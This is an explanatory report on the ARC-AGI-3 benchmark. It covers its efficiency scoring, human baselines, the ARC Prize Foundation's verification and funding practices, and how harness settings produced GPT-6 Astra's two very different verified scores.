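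According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure that a player could not get past the tutorial by luck. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs.

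The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 back for testing. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones use different mechanics by design.

### How the scoring works

A player could eventually finish many of these games by trying everything. The foundation therefore scores efficiency as well as success, with a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). If people typically need *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the technical report gives the level score as:

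*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a model that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score.

The printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both put the maximum at 115%. The lower figure seems to be the one in use, because *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes an agent built for these games, also gives 115% as the maximum.

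A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The invented game below has five levels, as in the technical report's examples, though the public games have six to ten.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
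| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 43% for the game. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, however fast the model was. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

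The weights and the squaring push low scores close to zero. A model that completed only the tutorial of a six-level game, at human speed, would score 1/21, or just under 5%, for that game. If it did this in one game out of ten and completed nothing in the others, its total would be about 0.5%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the score, since finishing later would have earned less than 4% for that level.

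A model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 while falling short of the human baseline on some levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's account of its human testing, describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level of every game, but the extra credit above 100% on one level can make up for a weaker score on another. In a five-level game, a model with 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last for a total of 100%. It can get that 70% with almost 20% more actions than the baseline.

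### The rules changed three weeks after launch

The human baseline was originally the second-best performance among about ten first-time players, and level scores were capped at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed on 14 April 2026 to the median player's performance on each level, and the cap rose to 115%.

The foundation gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a baseline close to the record measured luck as well as reasoning. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

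The new baseline is easier to match. Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 14, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old baseline would be 14 and the new one 20. A model that takes 28 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule and scores 51% under the new one. (When an even number of people complete a level, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts.) Anyone comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore needs to know which rule produced them.

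The change does not fully explain why sources disagree about the launch scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported one set of scores in March, and the April version of the technical report lists a different set.

| Model | The Decoder, March | Technical report, April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
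| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

GPT-5.4's score went down, although a more generous baseline and a higher cap should never lower the score of a given run. The foundation may have used new runs or different settings for some models, but the technical report gives no reason. All four models scored below 1% in both March and April, but Gemini ranked first in March and Claude ranked first in April.

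### Who set the human baseline?

The foundation recruited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where it ran sessions three times a week. It paid them a fixed fee of $115–140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they beat. They had one attempt at each game, without instructions, and nobody told them that the games were a test for AI. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The technical report counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation's separate account of the testing gives 458 participants, and its later publications round the number to 500. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games without really trying. The participants were ordinary people in that nobody selected them for skill, but they were not a random sample of humanity or of San Francisco residents.

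About ten people tried each candidate game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. This is a low bar, because a game that only one person in five could beat would still have a 62% chance of qualifying with ten testers. The 25 public games are the easier ones, and their success rates ranged from 10 out of 10 on r11l to 2 out of 14 on bp35. ARC Prize's figures for all 25 add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of these games, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

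The median comes only from people who completed the level, so a model that matches it is as efficient as a typical successful player and better than a typical player overall. If the foundation scored its human testers by the same formula, giving zero for each level they failed to finish, their average would be well below 100%.

In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 called the launch contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. The two percentages do measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people could beat, while the AI figure is an efficiency score with a squared penalty. But the choice of baseline cannot account for most of the gap. Doubling every human action count would at most quadruple a model's score, which would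 have raised the best launch score from 0.5% to at most 2%.

The same commenter objected that the scale can't measure performance far above the human level, and this has since become a practical problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but the score doesn't reflect this because it is capped at 100%.

### What does a high score support?

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Decoder reported that Chollet argued at the launch that a system with that ability should be able to beat these games, because ordinary people can beat them without help. This argument makes a high score necessary for AGI, so a low score counts heavily against a claim of AGI. A high score only removes one objection to the claim, because systems that are not AGI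 might also achieve one.

The foundation has kept to this position now that a model has scored close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one of the foundation's two test conditions and 62.7% in the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but repeats that saturating the benchmark is not "proof of achieving AGI".

There is a good case for reading more into a high score than the foundation does. Its April 2026 technical report argued that models could reason only in areas where they already had extensive knowledge and that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach, and it treated scores below 1% as support. The foundation also expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they won, but Astra then used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If the earlier scores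 were evidence that models could not adapt efficiently to new problems, Astra's results must be evidence that at least one model now can.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may tie the concept so closely to one class of puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 could reflect either that narrow aptitude or a broader ability to learn quickly. To tell which, testers would need to check whether models that do well on the games also learn quickly in very different settings.

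#### Preparation that nobody outside can see

Chollet's definition compares the skill a system reaches with the experience it needed to get there. ARC-AGI-3 counts the experience a model gains during the test, one action at a time, but it cannot count the experience from training. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then appear to learn the real ones quickly. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants its main leaderboard to discount it as far as possible, but a tester with only API access cannot see the training data.

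The foundation believes something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the benchmark. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. The hidden puzzles were therefore less new to it than Chollet's argument requires, even if it had never seen them.

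A simple test for such familiarity is to change the symbols that stand for the colours, since a solver that had grasped the rules in the abstract should do just as well with any symbols. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual ten numbers with characters such as "!" and "?" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%, though this result is less certain because that set is smaller. The experiment tested one model at medium reasoning effort, and unusual characters may simply be harder for a language model to process.

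### Do models find the intended rule?

In their main study, the same researchers examined whether models that give the right answer have understood the puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, leading models had passed the average human score, which an earlier study put at 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. But the score depends only on the final grid, and a person or model can produce the right grid using a rule the designers didn't intend.

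Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each centred on one of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for the rule in words as well as the answer. They sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit all the examples, and rules that did not fit. They compared the results with rules that people had written for an earlier study.

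In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude found. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This fits the examples only by accident, since the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude instead chose a colour by how rarely it appeared and how its number ranked, but still got the right answer.

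With text input, o3 at medium effort solved 77% of the puzzles without tools and 76% with them. People solved 73%. In the run with tools, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

So o3's accuracy overstated its grasp of the intended concepts, though it had found the intended rule for most of the puzzles it solved. The comparison with people is rough because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people might have used numerical shortcuts too, given the chance. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule may also differ from the way it reached its answer, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

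Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved only 29% of them even with tools, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the rule but failed to read or draw the grid correctly.

#### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study date from 2025. In *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, Beger and colleagues tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for its rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow the rule, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the normal way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21–58%.

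Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. The mistakes are more informative than the drop. Models often wrote a correct program for a rule but gave an answer elsewhere that contradicted it, so they had found the rule and failed to apply it. The researchers ran most models at low reasoning effort and did not give the five tests to ordinary people, who might also contradict themselves.

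The extra tests also produced a different ranking from ARC scores alone. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest of the five models at solving puzzles, 24 points behind Claude, but it passed all five extra tests about as often as Claude did.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found mixed evidence on whether models understand the puzzles. They built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and ran open-weight models on them. The best model answered 63% of the test grids correctly, but it got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If it had understood each puzzle either fully or not at all, the two figures would have been about the same. Inside the models, however, puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns even when the rules and scenes differed. This is what one would expect if the models had formed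 general ideas of those operations. The patterns matched broader concepts such as "inside and outside" much less closely.

Nobody has yet done a comparable study of how the latest models win at ARC-AGI-3, but the models' notes offer some clues. ARC Prize found that Astra kept track of games in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a maze game, with access to a code tool, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements. This looks much more like working out the rules than matching surface patterns, but ARC Prize chose these examples because they were interesting and did not grade the notes systematically.

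### Seeing the grid or solving the game?

ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception. They argue that models can read the grids well enough, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a specially built harness. But that harness let the model run code on the frames it had seen, which may have helped it read the grids as well as plan.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues, conversely, that perception matters more than planning on ARC-AGI-3. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically using 77% as many actions on those levels as the human baseline. The foundation noticed a similar all-or-nothing pattern in leading models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If this holds generally, a middling score mostly reflects how many games a model has understood, and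 the efficiency formula adds less information than its designers expected.

### What the games leave out

Each game has fixed rules, a definite way to win and at most seven kinds of action. The designers aimed for games a person could finish in about 20 minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who has found a rule can rely on it. In most jobs, the same action can succeed one day and fail the next, and a person has to judge from a few noisy results whether the plan was bad or just unlucky.

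The game world also doesn't change while a model thinks, and an undo key lets the player reverse many mistakes. The player doesn't have to deal with people who have competing aims, give misleading information or need persuading. The rules exclude language and practical knowledge to keep the test fair, so the score provides little evidence about performance on tasks that depend on them.

Winning is also well defined, even though the player has to discover how to win. A scientist choosing a research question or a manager setting priorities gets no comparable signal that the choice was right. The foundation acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and says it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

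The score also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, though many of those attempts failed. Astra was the more efficient learner as measured by number of actions, but it cost about 27 times as much per game.

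## How does the ARC Prize Foundation verify a score?

The ARC Prize Foundation calls a score verified if it ran the test itself on tasks it has not published. It has tested selected models this way since 2024, and in November 2025 it turned the practice into a formal programme called ARC Prize Verified. By then, companies were quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches and to raise money. ARC Prize said when it announced the programme that self-reported and third-party scores were often based on different tasks and prompts, so nobody could compare them properly. The programme added a badge for verified results and a panel of outside academics.

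Scores on published tasks can be misleading. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* listed early results on public and semi-private puzzles. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 39% of the public puzzles but only 17% of the semi-private ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%. ARC Prize could not tell how much of the gaps came from contamination, from programs tuned to the public puzzles, or from the public puzzles being easier.

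### Which models qualify

The ARC Prize Foundation chooses which models to test at its own discretion. Its current policy requires a commercial API to earn more than $10 million in gross revenue a month. The foundation wants "commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting", meaning that a company with many paying customers has to make its model useful for many things, not just ARC puzzles.

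This rule is a reasonable defence against a model that only solves ARC-style puzzles. It is much weaker against a large developer that adds such puzzles to otherwise broad training, because its customers lose nothing. Google presumably meets the threshold easily, yet its Gemini 3 Deep Think was the model that used the standard ARC colours without being told them. The rule also excludes small companies that sell a good model to few customers, unless they publish their whole system and apply as outside submitters.

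### How the foundation runs a test

For each new model, the foundation writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, then runs the model with its own benchmarking code. The file and the code are both open source, so anyone with API access can repeat the procedure on the public tasks.

Models get no extra tools by default. The foundation is especially strict about web search, because a search query could leak a hidden task onto the web. On ARC-AGI-3, a model plays the games through one of two harnesses. But the foundation controls only its own side of the connection, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model could use its provider's tools behind the API without the tester knowing.

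The foundation often tests a model at several reasoning levels. Sometimes it can't finish testing at one level because the API keeps timing out, and it has committed to disclosing any level it leaves out. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks a model did not finish count as wrong.

The leaderboard lists costs at retail prices, so readers can see what the same run would cost them. The foundation may have paid less if the provider donated credits.

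The foundation publishes a result within 30 days of finishing the test or, if it tested the model before release, within 30 days of the release. Sponsors cannot ask for more time. The rule sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so a developer could shelve a disappointing model and the foundation might never publish its score.

ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* is a typical results page. At maximum effort, the model scored 61.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.04 per puzzle. The page also lists which of the 120 public puzzles the model solved at each of three effort levels. For public puzzles, the foundation also releases the model's outputs, times and costs. Outsiders cannot inspect the runs on semi-private puzzles this way, so they have to trust the reported score.

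### The route for outside submissions

Many ARC-AGI systems come from researchers who build software around other companies' models. They can post their results on the foundation's Community Leaderboard. The foundation's board picks a few exceptional results to verify and consults the academic panel when it wants a second opinion.

The submitter must publish everything needed to run the system and package it as a notebook on Kaggle, a website that runs shared code. Foundation staff read the code to check that it does not record the hidden tasks or send them to unknown services. They then replace the public tasks with hidden ones and start the notebook, which must finish within 12 hours without further help. The system may call commercial APIs costing up to $10,000 in total, and the foundation reimburses up to $2,500 for a new verified high score.

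A time limit can change a score substantially. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a study of open models on ARC-AGI-2, reports results on the semi-private puzzles with a 12-hour limit on four modest AI chips. One set-up scored 18.9% because it left many puzzles unanswered. Another, with a schedule that fitted the limit, scored 44.0%, almost the same as the score on public puzzles without a time limit. Submitters on the verification route can rent faster machines, so time constrains them less.

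#### Do the public and hidden scores agree?

The foundation accepts an outside submission only if its public and semi-private scores are close. The permitted gap depends on the version.

| Version | How the foundation compares the sets | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public puzzles are easier | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Difficulty is closely matched | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public games are harder | 15 points |

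The ARC-AGI-3 row contradicts the foundation's technical report from April 2026, which called the hidden games significantly harder than the public ones. The foundation does not explain the reversal. The permitted gap applies in either direction, but readers can't judge whether a particular gap is suspicious without knowing which set is harder.

The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too tight. Each set has 120 puzzles, so a system with a true success rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points on each set and 5.6 points on the difference between its two scores. If the sets were independent samples of equal difficulty, the scores of such a system, with no unfair advantage on either set, would be within 3 points of each other only about 41% of the time. The foundation matched the sets using human results, which should raise that chance, but puzzles that are equally hard for people may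 not be equally hard for a model.

The limits are too loose for low scores. A system that scored 9% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and zero on the hidden ones would pass, even though it had shown no ability to solve new puzzles.

#### One submitter's experience

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the process from the submitter's side. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system in which several commercial models propose up to 29 answers to a puzzle and a judge model compares their reasoning. The foundation received the system on 15 December 2025 and announced the result 50 days later. The verified score was 72.9%, then the highest on the leaderboard. Land had measured 76.1% on the public puzzles.

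That gap of 3.2 points is just outside the current limit, although the foundation warns that older entries may not meet today's criteria. Part of the gap may be overfitting, since Land had tuned the system on the public puzzles. The verified system was also weaker, because the data-retention mode that protected the hidden puzzles switched off OpenAI's tool calls, so the models could no longer run and debug their code before answering. OpenAI's API was also unstable at the time. Land blames failed requests for most of the rise in cost, from $19.69 to $38.99 per puzzle, but could not check because the logs of the hidden run were unavailable.

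For a system like Land's, the verified score is more trustworthy evidence of performance on new puzzles than the self-reported score, but it less accurately reflects the system as its author built it.

### The Verified and Community leaderboards

The foundation measures the scores on its Verified Leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on public tasks, except for a few older results on semi-private puzzles, which come from the foundation's own runs. Community entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, and the foundation gives them a light review.

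In July 2026, a system called Tycho, at the top of the community list, reported 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games at a cost of $2,986. Another system near the top, baseline1, reported 99.0% for $400. Both may be excellent systems, but their makers could study the games beforehand. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the same games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score proves. It never puts public-set scores for ARC-AGI-3 on its official leaderboard.

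News coverage can easily mix the two kinds of score. In December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using GPT-5.2. Poetiq's verified score, from an earlier system built on Gemini 3 Pro, was 54.0%. The 21-point difference combines the effects of a new model, new software and a different set of puzzles, so it doesn't measure progress on one test.

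The foundation also runs yearly competitions on Kaggle, where programs run offline and the tasks never reach an outside API. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% last year. The competitions are a strong check on the programs entered, but they cannot cover models such as GPT-6 Astra, which run only on their developers' servers.

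### The $10,000 limit that Astra exceeded

The foundation's policy caps the cost of a single run on semi-private tasks at $10,000. The Verified Leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that to run, according to a note on the leaderboard.

All 12 semi-private runs that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra exceeded the cost limit. The runs covered six effort levels in each of the two harnesses and cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize discloses these costs, but neither its post on Astra nor the testing policy explains why the limit did not apply.

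An out-of-date policy page is not a sufficient explanation. The policy now describes both harnesses and links to Astra's results, so the foundation has revised it since the Astra tests, but the cap is still there. The foundation also knew about the problem months earlier. Its April technical report put the cost of testing a leading reasoning model on the full set of games at tens of thousands of dollars.

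The foundation introduced the limit in 2024 for outside submissions on ARC-AGI-1, reasoning that people who had to pay most of the bill would write more efficient code. The limit was not absolute even then. One of the first systems on that leaderboard, by the engineer Ryan Greenblatt, cost $40,000, according to the foundation's current community list.

Most likely, a cap written for short puzzles no longer fits long games, and the foundation preferred testing an important model to enforcing the cap. That was probably the right decision, since strict enforcement would have kept the most informative ARC-AGI-3 results off the leaderboard. But the exception is unwritten, so a smaller developer whose model costs $20,000 to test cannot know whether it would get the same treatment.

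### What a single run costs in certainty

The foundation runs each test once and doesn't explain why it doesn't average several runs. Secrecy is a better argument for this than cost, because every run sends the hidden tasks to outside servers again. The foundation cites exposure as a reason for limiting how many models it tests. Cost can't be the whole reason, since DeepSeek's run on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles cost about $5, at $0.04 per puzzle, and ten runs would have cost about $50.

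*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* provides the best available measurement of how much scores vary by chance between runs. NVARC, a small system from the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, was run repeatedly on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the difference between two runs. If other systems vary as much, two single-run scores must differ by about 5 points (1.96 × 2.7) for run-to-run variation to be an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek's improvement from 56.0% at high effort to 61.4% at maximum effort only just meets that threshold.

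DeepSeek's results on individual public puzzles are similarly uneven. It solved at least three puzzles at high effort that it failed at maximum effort. The extra thinking may have caused these failures, but they could also be due to chance, and one run at each effort level isn't enough to tell which.

Averaging repeated runs would not remove the luck in the choice of puzzles, which accounts for most of the uncertainty here. On 120 puzzles, a score like NVARC's winning 24% has a standard error of about 3.9 points, and removing all run-to-run variation would reduce it only to about 3.4. Repeated runs would help more with comparing two models on the same puzzles, which is what people mainly use a leaderboard for.

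A stranger example is that Astra scored higher in the standard harness with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). With 55 games, the standard error of that difference is at most about 8 points, so chance alone probably didn't produce the 18-point gap. A second run would have helped check for a technical fault, and the effort would have been small compared with the harm of misreading the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Chollet gave Astra's best standard-harness score as 66% in a post, while the foundation's table has 62.7%. The two figures may come from different runs, but there is no public explanation.

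### How independent is the foundation?

Four of the five questions about independence have straightforward answers: the foundation writes the tasks, runs the tests, chooses most of the settings and decides what to publish. Developers therefore have much less control than they do over the results tables they publish at launch, but verification depends heavily on one small organisation whose hidden-task results nobody else can reproduce.

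The foundation's funding is less independent, because AI labs have helped pay for a test that their own models would take. When it launched the Verified programme, the foundation also announced donations from five labs to fund more and better ARC-AGI-3 games, technical infrastructure and wider use by researchers. The March 2026 donor list in ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* shows Google as the largest donor with a stated amount, at $100,000. The list gives no amount for the venture capital firm a16z and includes one anonymous gift of $2,500, although the foundation's policy is to disclose all donors.

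The stated amounts add up to about $713,500. At retail prices, the 12 Astra runs alone cost about $358,500, or about half that total. OpenAI may have provided free credits, which the policy permits if the foundation discloses them, but ARC Prize does not say in its post who paid. This would matter more to readers than most entries on the donor list.

The foundation's testing policy bars sponsors from seeing hidden tasks or future designs, from delaying results, and from having any special influence on its benchmarks. On its fundraising page, however, the foundation offers donors a kind of influence that this policy rules out. Some donors may join advisory groups that contribute to "next-gen benchmark criteria", and major contributors may be invited onto the board, which chooses which outside submissions to verify. No evidence has emerged that a donor has changed a score.

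Board members and staff must disclose any shares in a lab whose models the foundation tests, and any advisory role or past or future job there. They must also take no part in decisions about that lab. The rule does not mention interests in that lab's competitors, which is a gap because Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop both sit on the board and work at Ndea, an AI company. However, the open-source code and fixed prompts leave little room for favouritism in an individual test.

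The academic panel reviews the scoring method, data security and publication standards. Its members are the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. Mitchell is a convincing choice for an independent reviewer because she co-wrote studies showing that models often solve ARC-style puzzles with unintended rules. In its 2025 announcement, the foundation also named a fourth member, Guy Van den Broeck, who is not on the current list. It said then that the panel would audit the testing process. It now describes the panel's work as a high-level review that does not cover every individual result, so the panel could easily miss a mistake in one model's configuration.

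If the foundation suspects that someone has targeted the hidden tasks or otherwise manipulated a result, it investigates, and the board recommends a response with advice from the panel. The foundation can remove the score, announce publicly that it was invalid and ban the submitter, permanently if necessary. The policy has no equivalent procedure for when the foundation departs from its own rules, as it did with the cost cap.

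## Why can one model get two verified scores, and which compares systems fairly?

The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-3 through two harnesses that differ in how much a model can carry over from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and summarising long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the semi-private games, both verified by the foundation, were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The foundation began reporting two results after OpenAI argued publicly that the original harness had held back an earlier model.

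### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, a record at the time. The low score still puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company read through the model's attempts and traced much of the poor performance to two features of the foundation's harness (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

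The first was that the harness kept the model's reply after every move but discarded its reasoning. On each turn, the harness sent the current grid, the model reasoned in private and replied with an action, and the game returned a new grid. Suppose the model had worked out that two blocks might be mirror images, and pressed "left" to check. On the next turn it could see that it had pressed "left", along with any brief note in its reply, but not the idea it was testing, so it had to interpret the game from the beginning again.

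The second was rolling truncation, in which the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. An efficient agent that NVIDIA tested on the public games averaged 36 moves per level, so 42 grids cover about one level of play. A model on the third level could therefore no longer see how it had solved the first, although the later levels build on the earlier ones.

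OpenAI reran the public games through its Responses API with two settings changed. The first retains the model's reasoning between requests. Each request includes the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the private reasoning that went with it. The second, compaction, summarizes the history when it grows too long, so the model loses detail but keeps what it has learned. Together, the two changes raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI did not give a separate score for each setting, so we don't know which contributed more.

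The foundation had run into a related problem in June. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (szatkus1, 2026), a forum post, shares a thread in which the foundation explained that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", and no reasoning. Only the reply carried over to the next move, so these models passed on almost nothing, while models that wrote more kept a running commentary. The foundation rewrote the prompt to state that the model's text would carry forward. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost about $40,000. The launch scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be too low, although the practical effect was small because every model scored below 1%.

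### Did Sol beat Claude Opus 5?

The foundation announced a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, almost four times Sol's record, five days before OpenAI published its result of 38.3%. OpenAI's result looked like a quick reply, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two scores.

The two scores differ in harness and games as well as model. Opus 5 used the official harness, and Sol used OpenAI's own. Verified scores come from the 55 semi-private games, while OpenAI used the 25 public ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games alone made a large difference.

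Whether Sol would beat Opus 5 on the semi-private games depends on how its new score of 38.3% is converted. If the score shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 22%, well below Opus 5. If it fell by the same 5.5 points, it would be about 33%, slightly above Opus 5. Both estimates are rough, and the public set is so small that the 38.3% score could itself have a standard error of almost 10 points. OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that its settings helped Sol, but it doesn't establish which model was better.

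The comparison of 13.3% with 38.3% is much sounder, because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

### Chollet's rule

In his response, reported by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if their developers did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He acknowledged that comparisons might not be equal when providers use different settings, but considered this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

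The Decoder took this as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. That seems right, since retained reasoning and compaction meet both of Chollet's conditions and the official run used neither. But the foundation still lists the old score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

According to The Decoder, the foundation may have used an older style of API for OpenAI's model that lacked features the Claude API already offered. If so, Opus 5 may have had better memory than Sol during the official tests, and the supposedly common harness did not test both models under the same conditions.

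Chollet's rule is also broader than the foundation's own practice. Several providers sell a code tool that any customer can switch on. It was not designed for ARC-AGI-3, so by Chollet's wording it could count as a general-purpose setting. Yet ARC Prize's testing policy leaves code execution off by default. Code execution matters in these games because a model can use it to write a small simulator and test moves before making them.

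### Astra's two columns

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the published scores and the cost per game, which is the cost of each run divided by 55.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost per game | Adapter score | Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
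| xhigh | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| high | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| none | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly changes with it in the adapter. Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

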